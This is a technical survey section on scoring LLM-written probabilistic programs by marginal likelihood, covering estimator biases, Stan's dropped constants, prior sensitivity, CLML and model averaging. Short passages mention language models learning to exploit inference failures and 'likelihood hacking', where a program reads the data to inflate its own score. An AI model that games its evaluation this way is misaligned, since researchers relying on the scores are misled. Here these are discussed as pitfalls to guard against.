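Both methods do well here because the coin has one parameter and its posterior has a single, nearly symmetrical peak. Many machine-written programs have neither property. For example, the posterior of a mixture model with five interchangeable components has 5! = 120 copies of the same peak, one for each way of labelling the components. Laplace's method covers only one of them, so its estimate of the log marginal likelihood is too low by log 120, or 4.8 nats.

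Hierarchical models cause different problems. In the eight-schools model, as the spread of the school effects shrinks towards zero and all the effects move to the common mean, the joint density grows without limit under most of the usual priors, so it has no peak at which to apply the Laplace approximation. The BIC penalty depends on which parameters are counted: it is 10.4 nats if the eight school effects, the common mean and the spread are all included, but 2.1 nats if only the mean and spread are.

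### Lower bounds from importance sampling

Importance sampling draws θ from a distribution q that is easy to sample and corrects for the mismatch with a weight:

w(θ) = p(data | θ) p(θ) / q(θ)

The average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z. Its logarithm is on average too low, because the logarithm punishes low estimates more than it rewards high ones: an estimate 50% below Z loses 0.69 nats, and one 50% above gains only 0.41. The result is a lower bound:

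log Z ≥ average of log [(1/K) Σ w(θₖ)], with K draws from q

With K = 1, this is the evidence lower bound (ELBO) used in variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation. As K grows, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K.

Domke chose this method because estimates from posterior samples have a poor reputation. The usual way to choose q is to optimise it, but optimisation is hard to make reliable across thousands of different programs. Domke instead ran Stan's MCMC sampler on each program and set q to a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the draws. Each bound used K = 25 and was averaged over 10,000 repetitions. In Domke's tests, fitting q this way was faster than optimising it and at least as accurate.

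The bound is tight if the posterior is close to Gaussian. Suppose the posterior of one parameter instead has two equal bell-shaped peaks, each with standard deviation 1, ten units apart. The matched Gaussian is centred between them, where the posterior density is close to zero. The bound is 3.7 nats too low with K = 1, but only about 0.04 nats too low with K = 25. With ten such independent parameters, the bound is 37 nats too low with K = 1, and an accurate estimate would need tens of thousands of draws instead of 25.

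An estimator's bias becomes selection bias when the gap between the estimated and true log marginal likelihood differs among the serious candidates. Domke shows that a gap of the same size for every model does no harm, because it cancels when the system compares them. Gaps for models with negligible posterior probability don't matter either. Underestimating by 3.7 nats cuts a model's weight by a factor of about 40. Gaps are largest for models whose posteriors have several peaks or strong skew, or that have a spread parameter controlling the width of many other parameters. Hierarchical models belong to the last group, so a search scored this way leans towards simpler structures even when the data don't support them.

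One advantage of a lower bound for automated search is that a program can't win by having a loose bound. Apart from random noise, a bad q can only lower the program's score.

### Tempered sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. The tempered version moves a population of parameter values, called particles, from the prior to the posterior in small steps. At each stage the particles follow a distribution proportional to p(θ) p(data | θ)^β, where β rises from 0 (the prior) to 1 (the posterior). A step goes like this:

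1. Choose an increase Δβ small enough that no handful of particles takes nearly all the weight.
2. Give each particle the weight p(data | θᵢ)^Δβ, and add the logarithm of the average weight to a running total.
3. Resample, so that particles with high weights get copied and those with low weights tend to disappear.
4. Move each particle with a few MCMC steps, so that the copies spread out.

When β reaches 1, the running total is the estimate of log Z:

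log Z ≈ Σ over steps of log [(1/N) Σ p(data | θᵢ)^Δβ]

SMC can handle a distribution with several peaks if the particles reach all of them while β is small and the distribution is still fairly flat. It fails if there are too few particles, if the MCMC moves are too short, or if a narrow peak becomes important only near the end, when no particle is close to it. It also takes a lot of computation, since each particle needs new likelihood evaluations for every move at every step.

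Karwowski and colleagues computed their reward using SMC with 500 particles. For their three coin flips, even 500 plain draws from the prior would estimate the Z of an honest program to within about 3%. To allow for noise, they flagged a program only if the logarithm of its total data mass differed from 0 by more than 0.05. They warn that models with intractable likelihoods would need approximate inference, and that a language model could learn to exploit the inference algorithm's failures.

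*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses two of these estimators. A language model proposes scientific models, and the system chooses experiments to tell them apart. For chemical reaction rates and blood glucose, the candidates are deterministic equations with measurement noise. An optimiser fits them, and BIC turns each fit into a score with almost no extra computation. For a simulated neuron with random internal dynamics, Murphy used tempered SMC with 64 particles for the parameters and estimated each likelihood from 128 simulated paths of the neuron's hidden state.

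That nesting introduces a bias. The inner estimate of the likelihood is right on average, but it no longer is once raised to the power β, so the intermediate stages of the tempering are slightly wrong. Murphy also reports that one version of the code moved out-of-range proposals back to the edge of the prior instead of rejecting them, which can bias both the posterior and Z. Murphy therefore calls the scores approximate predictive weights and doesn't treat them as calibrated Bayes factors.

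### Simulators with no written likelihood

Some scientific models are programs that generate data without any formula for the probability of what they generate. One can run a simulation of a neuron a thousand times and still have no value for p(data | θ). Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, dealt with this by learning the likelihood from simulations. Their system, ModelSMC, draws parameters from the prior and runs the proposed simulator, 5,000 times by default. A neural network then estimates the density of the output for given parameters, and the system averages that density at the real data over prior draws. (The SMC in the name refers to a population of models, not of parameter values.)

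Training a new network for every proposed simulator would be slow, so Wahl and colleagues used TabPFN, a network already trained on a wide variety of tables. It takes the simulated examples as input and returns a density without further training. In an ablation on neuron recordings, they cut the number of simulations to 1,000, 500 and 200. The median final score worsened by 8 to 14 nats, with no clear trend and wide overlap between runs. This is weak evidence about the estimator's accuracy, because they used the same network to guide the search and to compute the final score. They acknowledge that errors in the learned likelihood may bias the weights.

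Their formula also differs from the Z in this section because it averages over θ separately for each observation and multiplies the results, as if each observation had its own parameters. That makes sense for recordings from different cells. For the 20 flips of a single coin, it would give each flip a probability of 1/2 and the whole sequence a log probability of −13.86 nats, the same as the fair-coin model, so no sequence of flips could favour one model over the other.

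Murphy also tried an older alternative, *synthetic likelihood*, which reduces each simulated dataset to a few summary numbers, such as a neuron's spike count, and fits a Gaussian to them. The score is the density of the summaries rather than the raw data, so every candidate must use the same summaries. Murphy found that this method was not much faster than simulating the hidden state.

### Infinite priors, bad chains and missing constants

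Some errors come from the program or the software, and even a perfect estimator would reproduce them. Multiplying an improper prior such as p(σ) ∝ 1/σ by 1,000 leaves the posterior unchanged but multiplies Z by 1,000, so Z has no correct value. It is easy to use an unnormalized prior by accident in Stan, because a parameter without a stated prior gets a flat one with density 1. Even if the parameter is limited to values between 0 and 10, its prior then has total mass 10, which adds 2.3 nats to the score.

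Limits on parameters can also lower the score. If a Stan program declares a parameter positive and gives it a normal prior centred on zero, Stan doesn't rescale the remaining half of the distribution, so the score drops by 0.69 nats for each such parameter. Domke accepted this bias because such limits are common in good models and their effect is hard to correct automatically.

MCMC that hasn't converged also causes errors. If a chain gets stuck in a minor peak with 1% of the posterior probability, a Gaussian matched to its draws covers only that peak, and the estimate is about 4.6 nats too low. Other scores can be too favorable instead, as with RefineStat's unconverged program that appeared to beat the expert's.

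The easiest error to miss comes from Stan dropping additive constants. For a statement such as `bias ~ normal(0.5, 0.1)`, Stan by default leaves out the terms of the log density that don't depend on any parameter. This saves time and doesn't affect MCMC, but the density needs those terms to integrate to 1. Without them, the marginal likelihood Z is wrong by an amount that depends on the prior.

Domke's published coin results show this pattern. The table covers three priors that the language model wrote for a coin that looks standard. The scores are for the sequence of 20 flips, and scoring the number of heads instead would shift every exact score by the same amount.

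| Prior on the bias | Exact log Z | Log Z without the prior's constant | Weight per program in Domke's results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | −13.61 | −13.61 | about 0.1 |
| Normal, mean 0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | −13.43 | −14.82 | about 0.03 |
| Beta(60, 60), concentrated near 0.5 | −13.71 | −97.67 | very low |

The exact scores are within 0.3 nats of each other, so the three programs should have similar weights, with the normal prior slightly ahead. The published weights instead match the column without constants, including the ratio of about 3.3 between the first two rows. Domke's list of five ways a Stan program can have an incorrectly normalised density doesn't include dropped constants.

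The effect grows with the number of unknowns. In Domke's polling problem, the winning program models a politician's popularity as a random walk with 364 daily steps, each with a standard deviation of 10. A lower-scoring program uses a standard deviation of 5. If those scores also lack the constants, the winning program gained an advantage of 364 × log 2, or 252 nats, that is unrelated to the data.

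A program can keep the constants by writing `target += normal_lpdf(...)` instead of using the tilde. Domke rejected every program containing `target +=`, because the same command can add any number to the score. It is safer to fix the problem outside the program, by having the system use Stan's compiled model to evaluate the full log density, constants included, when it computes Z.

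## What the marginal likelihood rewards and when it misleads

The program with the highest Z can still be the wrong one to choose, even if the system computes every Z exactly and every program is a probability model with a total data mass of 1. Z scores a model before fitting, so the prior counts as much as the likelihood. Z therefore works well for choosing between hypotheses stated in advance, but less well for choosing a model to predict future data. It can fail completely if the author of the prior has already seen the data.

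### The case for the marginal likelihood

Unlike other scores, the marginal likelihood Z gives Bayes factors. If a model's log Z is 3 nats higher than a rival's, its odds over that rival are multiplied by about 20.

Z also penalises flexibility without a separate rule for doing so. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, give the usual approximation for one parameter:

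Z ≈ (likelihood at the best fit) × (posterior width / prior width)

The ratio of widths is the *Occam factor*, after Occam's razor. It is small when the data rule out many of the parameter values that the prior allowed. For the coin that landed heads 14 times in 20 flips, the log likelihood at the best bias is −12.22 and log Z is −13.61, so the Occam factor is e^(−1.39), or 0.25. Roughly a quarter of the biases that the uniform prior allowed are compatible with the flips.

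Lotfi and colleagues illustrate the penalty with the irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had considered explaining them by an undiscovered planet, orbital debris or a change to Newton's law of gravity. General relativity fits the observed orbit and could have fitted almost no other, so its marginal likelihood is much higher than those of the other explanations.

The penalty depends on the priors, not on the number of parameters. BIC applies the same penalty to every parameter, but Llorente and colleagues point out that under Z each parameter's penalty depends on its prior. A model with hundreds of parameters can score well if their joint prior allows only a narrow range of datasets. In a talk on Bayesian model choice, Fortuin (2026) argued that simplicity has no practical universal definition and can only be defined relative to a prior belief or a system of representation.

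Another argument for Z is consistency. If one of the candidate models, for some value of its parameters, generated the data, then under mild conditions its posterior probability approaches 1 as the data accumulate. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2022) reviews these results. The priors affect how soon the probability gets close to 1, but not the terms that dominate in large samples.

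### Z as a running score for predictions

By the chain rule of probability, log Z is a sum of predictions, each made from the data points before it:

log Z = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

For the flips 1, 1, 0 and a uniform prior on the bias, the model gives the first head a probability of 1/2. After one head it gives the next head 2/3, and after two heads it gives tails 1/4. The product is 1/12, the same Z as before. The model predicts each flip using only the earlier ones, so a flexible model scores lower at the start, when its parameters are still uncertain.

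Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, turned this into an exact link with cross-validation. Leave out p data points, fit the model to the rest, and take the average log probability of a left-out point. Average that over every possible choice of p points, and add up the results for p = 1 to n. The total is log Z. For the three flips:

| Flips left out | Flips used for fitting | Average log probability of a left-out flip |
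| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | −0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.87 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Sum | | −2.48 |

Fong and Holmes also proved that the log predictive probability is, up to a scale factor, the only score of this kind whose total doesn't depend on the order of the data.

The link also shows that Z can mislead because it includes predictions made with little or no data. The last row involves no fitting and scores only the prior. More generally, 10% of the terms in the sum come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it a bit odd to use validation sets as large as the whole dataset. Predictions from so little data may not matter to someone who plans to fit the model to all of it.

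### Prior width

Suppose an experiment puts an effect at 2.5 standard errors from zero. With everything measured in standard errors, the estimate has a normal distribution around the true effect with standard deviation 1. One model says the effect is exactly zero. The other gives it a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation w. The Bayes factor in favour of an effect is

(1 / √(1 + w²)) × exp(3.125 × w² / (1 + w²))

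where 3.125 is half of 2.5².

| Prior width w | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Odds, if equal beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.71 | 3.4 to 1 for an effect |
| 10 | 2.48 | 1.00 | 2.2 to 1 for an effect |
| 100 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 4.4 to 1 against an effect |

Widening the prior from 10 to 100 hardly changes the posterior, but it switches the preferred model from the one with an effect to "no effect". As w grows, the exponential factor levels off at about 23, which is the ratio of the estimate's likelihood under the best-fitting effect to its likelihood under zero effect. The factor in front keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/w, so with a wide enough prior, "no effect" has the higher marginal likelihood whatever the estimate. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox, because a conventional significance test would reject "no effect" here with a p-value of 0.012.

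The calculation is correct, because a prior width of 100 implies that the effect is probably dozens of standard errors from zero, and an estimate of 2.5 is evidence against that. But people who write such a prior usually mean only that they don't know the size of the effect. Language models may well copy this habit from the published code they learned from.

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) give a similar case in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*. Widening a prior's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 divides the marginal likelihood by about ten but has no appreciable effect on the posterior. They conclude that anyone who uses marginal likelihoods "had better be willing to defend every detail" of the prior. In a long machine-written program, nobody has thought about some of the numbers that specify the prior.

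The cost applies to each parameter, so a careless default can change which structure wins. Fong and Holmes simulated 100 points from a straight line and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. They varied the prior variance of the slope and the quadratic coefficient, and computed both log Z and a version that skips the predictions based on less than 10% of the data:

| Prior variance | log Z: constant | log Z: line | log Z: quadratic | Skipping 10%: constant | Skipping 10%: line | Skipping 10%: quadratic |
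| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 | −153.80 | −150.39 | −150.94 |
| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 | −153.80 | −150.77 | −151.90 |
| 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |

With the widest prior, log Z is highest for the constant, which is the wrong model. Raising the prior variance from 1 to 10,000 makes the prior 100 times as wide, which should lower log Z by about log 100, or 4.6 nats, per coefficient. It fell by 4.6 nats for the line and 9.1 for the quadratic. When the score leaves out the earliest predictions, the same change lowers it by only 0.1 nats for the line and 0.4 for the quadratic, and the line scores highest in every row.

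Skipping early predictions works only if the rest of the data can overwhelm the prior. Gelman and colleagues discuss a study whose data can't do this. It reported that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters than other parents, with a standard error of 3.3. The proportion of girls at birth varies so little across populations that a real difference of even one point would be surprising. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the difference is positive is 99.2%. Under a prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best estimate falls to 0.007 points.

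By the formula above, the sceptical prior has almost exactly the same Z as "no difference", so the study provides almost no evidence about differences of a realistic size. Among priors centred on zero, Z is highest when the standard deviation is about 7 points, where it is 4.7 times the Z of "no difference". A search that maximised Z would therefore choose a prior that anyone who knows about birth ratios would reject.

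### Evidence for the prior, or performance after fitting?

Lotfi and colleagues argue that prior sensitivity is not a defect in Z, and that people use Z to answer the wrong question. Z evaluates the prior, but someone choosing a model for prediction wants to know how well the fitted model, the posterior, will do on new data. A model with a vague prior can learn quickly and predict well, yet still have a low Z because its first few predictions were poor.

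Their clearest example uses sums of sine and cosine waves. They generated 100 noisy points from a model with nine frequencies and compared a nine-frequency model with a three-frequency one, giving every coefficient a standard normal prior. The nine-frequency model contains the true curve and fitted it much better, but its log Z was 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency model. On average, the larger model predicted better once it had seen more than about 50 points, but its Z didn't overtake the smaller model's until 297 points. Selecting by Z would therefore eventually give the true model, as consistency requires, but between those two sample sizes it would give the worse predictor.

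Lotfi and colleagues also tried a nine-frequency model with a more realistic prior, which made the coefficients smaller at higher frequencies, as in the simulation. It predicted well with both little and much data. The first nine-frequency model had the right structure but a low Z because of its prior, so discarding it would have led to the wrong conclusion about the number of frequencies.

A less controlled test used 25 neural networks that classify images. When the prior on the weights was narrow, networks with a higher estimated Z tended to be more accurate. As the prior widened, the correlation turned negative, although the networks' accuracy barely changed. These estimates came from the Laplace approximation, which covers only one peak of a complicated posterior, so the test is weaker evidence about Z itself than the wave example, where the calculation was exact.

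Lotfi and colleagues also point out that Z and Bayesian prediction average in different ways. One can write log Z as

log Z = (average log likelihood over the posterior) − KL(posterior ‖ prior)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The first term averages the scores of individual parameter values. A Bayesian prediction instead averages their probabilities before scoring, which can be much better if different parameter values make different mistakes, but Z does not reward that diversity.

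### The conditional marginal likelihood

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose the *conditional log marginal likelihood* (CLML), which drops the early terms of the chain rule:

CLML = log p(yₘ, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The first m − 1 points update the original prior, and the resulting posterior serves as the prior for scoring the rest. The score that Fong and Holmes used in their regression averages this kind of score over many ways of dividing the data.

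Suppose we split the experiment in the earlier example into two halves, and each gives an estimate of 2.5 with a larger standard error of 1.41. If we fit on the first half and score only the second, the odds in favour of an effect are 2.5, 3.4 and 3.4 to 1 for prior widths of 1, 10 and 100, so widening the prior no longer reverses the conclusion.

The CLML also works with some improper priors. It equals log Z for all the data minus log Z for the early data, so the arbitrary constant in a prior such as p(σ) ∝ 1/σ cancels, as long as the early data give a proper posterior. Statisticians have used this cancellation since the 1990s in partial and intrinsic Bayes factors.

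In the wave example, the CLML ranked the nine-frequency model higher after conditioning on 85 points. The printed scores are 28.9 for that model and 11.45 for the other, but 28.9 is probably a mistake, because it repeats the model's log Z and 15 points with the stated noise can't score more than about 21 nats. The learning curves still support the ranking. In separate experiments, Lotfi and colleagues used each score to tune Gaussian processes whose kernels contained neural networks. Tuning by CLML gave better predictions than tuning by Z with few training examples, and the gap closed as the number of examples grew.

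Andreas Kirsch wrote the main published reply, first as a poster, *Bayesian Model Selection* (2023), and also as a longer post for the ICLR machine-learning conference, *On Bayesian Model Selection*. Kirsch agrees that Z is rarely the right choice for prediction, but doubts that the CLML is better than ordinary validation. Z is the area under a model's whole learning curve, and the CLML is the area under the later part, so both reward a model for continuing to learn while it is being scored. Someone who will fit a model once and then use it needs only the height of the curve at the end, which cross-validation estimates directly.

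Kirsch also found a bug in the first version of the neural network experiments. The code had computed a validation loss, using predictions averaged over the posterior, instead of the CLML. Lotfi and colleagues corrected it and replied that it affected one panel of one figure, that the conclusion stayed the same, and that almost all their other experiments used exact calculations. They also said that the CLML had correlated with accuracy better than validation loss did. Kirsch objected that this comparison used the validation loss of single networks, and that the averaged version, computed by accident the first time, had done better than the CLML. The dispute is about which replacement for the marginal likelihood is best, and it does not affect the wave example.

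Kirsch tested three combinations of prior and noise level in a linear regression with 64 inputs. Z did not identify the combination that predicted best. The CLML, with half the data used for fitting and half for scoring, identified it only with at least 400 of the 500 training points. So the CLML isn't a reliable fix for small datasets, where it differs most from Z.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends Z and calls the debate far from concluded. It relies on PAC-Bayes theorems, which bound a model's expected error on new data using its fit to the training data and the distance (KL divergence) between posterior and prior. Under some conditions, a higher Z implies a better bound. Lotfi and colleagues accept the theorem, but note that it covers the average performance of single posterior draws and that the model must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Adding log k to the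 KL term can extend the bound to all k models on a list drawn up in advance. For a thousand programs, log k is 6.9 nats. A language model that writes new programs after reading the data has no such list, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Priors written after seeing the data

The Occam factor penalises a prior for spreading over values that the data rule out. An author who has seen the data can avoid the penalty by excluding those values from the prior. In the effect example, a prior centred on 2.5 with almost no width beats "no effect" by 23 to 1. The prior is proper, and the model has a total data mass of 1. No prior can do better, because Z can't exceed the likelihood at the best fit.

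A program for coin flips can go much further by giving each flip its own bias:

```python
flips = [1, 1, 0]

with pm.Model() as copied:
    pm.Bernoulli("flip", p=[0.999, 0.999, 0.001], observed=flips)
```

This program gives the observed flips a probability of 0.997, compared with 1/8 for the fair coin. Its probabilities for all eight possible sequences add up to 1, so it is a valid probability model. But it contains no information about the coin itself and can't predict a fourth flip. LOO wouldn't expose this either, because the left-out flip is already in the program text.

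The problem appears only when the author and program are considered together, because the author would have written different biases for different flips. The scores the author would have achieved on the eight possible sequences add up to 8 × 0.997, or almost 8, even though each program on its own spreads a total probability of 1 over those sequences. (If the program calculated the biases from `flips` while running, its own total data mass would be almost 8, which makes it a case of likelihood hacking.) A milder habit, writing a single bias equal to the observed share of heads, gives a total of 2.9 for three flips.

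In a less obvious, real example, Lotfi and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process whose average curve was a small neural network, and trained the network by maximising Z. The curve followed the training points closely but made confident, wrong predictions elsewhere. The Occam factor didn't prevent this because it doesn't penalise the average curve. They warn that appeals to Occam's razor make it seem safe to keep widening a search for models with higher Z, when this can lead directly to overfitting. The CLML doesn't solve this either if the search can fit the points used for scoring.

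BoxLM set the range of a prior from the observed dugong lengths, which probably made little difference because the score was LOO. This choice could matter a lot if the score were Z, because narrowing a uniform prior to a tenth of its width raises log Z by up to 2.3 nats per parameter, as long as the range still covers the values that fit the data.

Statisticians don't reject every use of data in a prior. Gelman and colleagues argue that a sensible prior has to take the measurement process into account, although they don't think it should depend explicitly on the measured values. In practice, several kinds of data-based prior are common:

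- **A wide prior on the scale of the data.** The *unit information prior* carries about as much information as one observation. If the effect estimate came from 100 observations, its width is 10 standard errors. Centring it on the estimate instead of on zero raises the odds only from 2.20 to 2.26. With a width of 1, the same shift raises them from 3.4 to 16.
- **A few shared settings estimated from many groups.** This is *empirical Bayes*, which picks the settings of the prior that maximise Z. It is reasonable when, for example, a dozen hospitals determine the mean and spread of their death rates. In the effect example there is only one group, and tuning the width of a zero-centred prior gives 5.5 to 1 at a width of 2.3. A fully Bayesian version puts a prior on the settings and averages over them, which avoids using the data twice but is harder to compute.
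- **A prior based on separate data.** The author uses one part of the data to write the prior, and the system computes Z on the rest.

Llorente and colleagues are warier of using the whole likelihood, rescaled to integrate to 1, as the prior, because this uses all the data twice. This is the prior that gave the 16 to 1 ratio for the effect.

For automated discovery, separate data is the easiest of these to enforce, but the system has to keep the data used for scoring out of the language model's prompt, along with any plots, summaries or advice based on it. Hiding the data won't help with well-known datasets that the language model saw in training.

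### When every candidate is wrong

The consistency result assumes that one candidate is true, which is rare outside simulations. According to Llorente and colleagues, when no candidate is true, the posterior probability of the model that can get closest to the true distribution in KL divergence still goes to 1 as the data accumulate.

Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.6, and the two candidate models fix it at 0.5 and 0.8. On average, each flip favours the fair coin by 0.085 nats. After 100 flips, the odds typically favour the fair coin by about 4,700 to 1, even though that model is false. These odds compare only the two candidates, and neither has the true bias of 0.6. A posterior probability of 99.9% reported by a discovery system has the same limitation, because it depends on which models the language model happened to write.

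Log Z is the total score for predicting the data one point at a time, even if none of the models is true. But with limited data, the ranking of models can depend on how many points have been scored. Kirsch describes learning curves that cross, where a model with a well-chosen prior and a poor structure predicts better at first, then falls behind one that started badly but can get closer to the truth. The first model's early lead still counts in Z long after the second has begun to predict better.

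The model closest in KL divergence to the distribution of the data can still give a wrong explanation. KL divergence measures overall fit, so the model can be wrong about the quantity a scientist needs, such as the chance of an extreme value or the effect of an intervention.

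## Weighting many generated models instead of choosing one

A system that returns only its best program discards whatever the other programs got right. The Bayesian alternative is to keep all the programs and average their predictions, weighting each program by its probability given the data. This requires a prior over programs. A language model can supply one because it assigns a probability to every program it might write for a given problem. Model discovery then becomes Bayesian inference in which the program is the unknown.

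### A language model as a prior

In Large Language Bayes, Domke's system, the user describes a problem in plain language, lists the format of the data, and names the quantities to predict. Let t be this text, x the data, m a program and z the quantities to predict. The language model defines p(m | t), and the PPL defines p(z, x | m). Their product is a joint distribution over everything except the text:

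p(z, x, m | t) = p(m | t) p(z, x | m)

Conditioning on the data and summing over programs gives the answer:

p(z | x, t) = Σₘ p(m | x, t) p(z | x, m), where p(m | x, t) ∝ p(m | t) p(x | m)

The last factor, p(x | m), is the program's marginal likelihood Z. Statisticians have long used this kind of sum, called *Bayesian model averaging*, but the source of the prior is new. The programs can have completely different parameters, as long as they all predict z.

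Strictly, the prior is over pieces of code, not the models they express. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out that two strings can compute the same function but have different probabilities. Domke's sum adds the probabilities of all versions of a model, so a model has a high prior if the language model tends to write it in one form or another.

### Sampling instead of summing

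Nobody can sum over every possible program. The probabilities p(m | t) are often unavailable too, because some companies don't disclose them and because a language model that reasons before it writes can reach the same program in many ways. Domke's practical recipe needs only samples:

1. Have the language model write N programs from the same description, and discard any that don't compile.
2. For each program, run MCMC to get a posterior for z, and estimate Z.
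3. Divide each Z by the sum of all of them. These are the weights.
4. Average the posteriors using the weights.

The prior doesn't appear in step 3 because it has already had its effect in step 1. A program's importance weight is its posterior probability divided by the probability of sampling it:

p(m | x, t) / p(m | t) = p(x | m) / p(x | t)

The denominator on the right is the same for every program, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. A program that the language model writes 30 times enters the average 30 times, so multiplying its weight by p(m | t) would count the prior twice.

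The prompt contains the format of the data but none of the values, so the language model can't copy the data into its priors. The disadvantage is that nothing steers it towards programs that fit. Suppose no program's prediction differs from the final answer by more than δ. Domke shows that, for large N, the variance of the estimate is at most

(δ²/N) × [1 + χ²(p(m | x, t) ‖ p(m | t))]

The chi-squared divergence χ² is large if the posterior favours programs that the language model rarely writes. Sampling many programs that fit badly increases it much less. The prior therefore needs to be broad, and Domke prompts the language model to be creative. If the model writes the best program once in 1,000 attempts on average, a batch of 1,024 has a 36% chance of not containing it. The weights of the other programs would still add up to 1, so the user couldn't tell from them that the best program was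 missing.

### Five test problems

Domke invented new problems so that the language model, Llama-3.3-70B, couldn't recall published solutions. Llama wrote 1,024 Stan programs for each problem description, or 16,384 for the hardest problem. Domke compared the weighted average of these programs with a *flat average*, which gives every working program the same weight.

| Problem | Programs that ran | Programs with most of the weight | Weighted versus flat average |
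| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin, three descriptions | 989, 983 and 848 | many | answers follow the descriptions |
| Rain tomorrow | 960 | one | 0.793 versus 0.573 |
| Polling | 568 | one | no obvious benefit |
| City temperatures | 736 | one | no obvious benefit |
| Gold in a rod, 30 tests | 192 of 16,384 | three | slightly better |
| Gold in a rod, 150 tests | 71 of 16,384 | one | much better |

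In the coin problem, the data are always 14 heads in 20 flips, but the user describes the coin as fresh from the US mint, apparently standard, or bent. For the coin from the mint, two programs had the highest weights, about 0.036 each. Several hundred programs with a tighter prior around 0.5 had only 0.0032 each, but their combined weight was greater than that of the top two. The language model's prior thus affected the result through how many programs of this kind the model wrote.

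In the rain problem, it rained on 8 of 22 days, including the last three. Programs that treat the days as independent put the chance of rain tomorrow near 0.36. Programs in which each day depends on the one before put it near 0.67. The weighted answer is higher than both because it comes almost entirely from one program, in which the odds of rain carry over from day to day with a separate noise term for each of the 21 changes. (Domke's appendix says that 742 programs ran, not 960.)

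This program's win is surprising because its noise terms have a very wide prior (a Cauchy distribution with scale 10), which should lower Z. The missing constants that seem to affect Domke's coin scores could explain the win. If Stan dropped them here too, each noise term raised the log score by log(10π), or 3.4 nats, for a total of 72 nats. A simple program with uniform priors on the chance of rain after a wet day and after a dry day has an exact log Z of −13.0. Since Z can't exceed 1, no valid model of these data could beat that program by more than 13 nats, far less than 72. The answer of 0.793 may therefore come from a software default rather than the data.

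The example of the coin from the mint has the same problem. The two leading programs have 11 times the weight of the others, but exact calculation shows that their Z is only about 4% higher. The missing constants account for a factor of 10 in the weights.

For the city temperatures, 44 of the 50 true values fell inside the 90% intervals under both kinds of averaging. The gold problem is the only one in which weighting clearly helped and the truth was known, since Domke had simulated the data from a formula. With 150 tests, the weighted answer came close to the true density of gold along the rod. Missing constants could have influenced the choice of program here as well. The three leading programs for the smaller dataset include a standard normal unknown at each of the 100 positions to be predicted, and omitting the constants for these unknowns would raise a program's score by 92 nats. The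 chosen program predicted well, but the experiment is weak evidence that it was chosen because of its marginal likelihood.

Even with the constants restored, the weights would still depend on coding style. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, compared two ways of writing the eight-schools model. The *centred* version draws each school's effect from a normal distribution with the common mean and spread. The *non-centred* version draws a standard normal number, multiplies it by the spread and adds the mean. Both versions are the same model, with the same Z, but Domke's estimator, a lower bound on log Z, gave the non-centred version 1.9 times the weight. With 64 groups instead of eight, the ratio was 8.9.

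This matters in practice because language models differ in how often they write the centred form. In 360 programs from six language models, Xu found that the share of centred programs ranged from 0% to 100% across the language models. Always preferring one form wouldn't help, since the centred version gets the higher bound for some other statistical models. Xu's remedy is to generate alternative versions of each program, check that they are equivalent, and keep the highest bound. This is safe because every version's bound lies below the same true value.

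### Why one program takes all the weight

In most of Domke's problems, averaging a thousand programs amounted to choosing one. Scoring errors may explain some of this, but it would often happen even with perfect scores. If one program predicts each observation better than another by ε nats on average, the odds in its favor after n observations are e^(εn). A gap of 0.05 nats means about 5% more probability per observation, which hardly matters for prediction, but it gives odds of 4.5 to 1 after 30 observations and about 1,800 to 1 after 150.

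If one of the candidates is true, the weight should concentrate on it, but the weight can also concentrate on one model when none of them is true, giving that model more confidence than the data justify. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents this in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where almost all the probability went to one model although the models did not differ greatly on other measures of fit.

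*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example with two candidate models, which assign an event probability 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the event is heads and the coin is fair, so both candidates are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. With 54 heads in 100 flips, the odds are 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1, in favour of 0.8. In about three-quarters of such experiments, the odds reach at least 256 to 1 in favour of one candidate or the other. Someone who repeated the experiment could easily become just as sure of the opposite conclusion.

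### Stacking

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call Bayesian model averaging flawed when the true process isn't among the candidates, a situation known as *M-open*. They recommend *stacking*, which chooses the weights that make the combined prediction as good as possible. The weights w₁, w₂, … can't be negative, must add up to 1, and maximise

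Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ, mₖ)

where x₋ᵢ is all the data except xᵢ. The ingredients are the same leave-one-out predictions that LOO uses, but stacking averages the models' probabilities before it takes the logarithm. A mediocre model can therefore earn weight if it does well on the points where the others fail.

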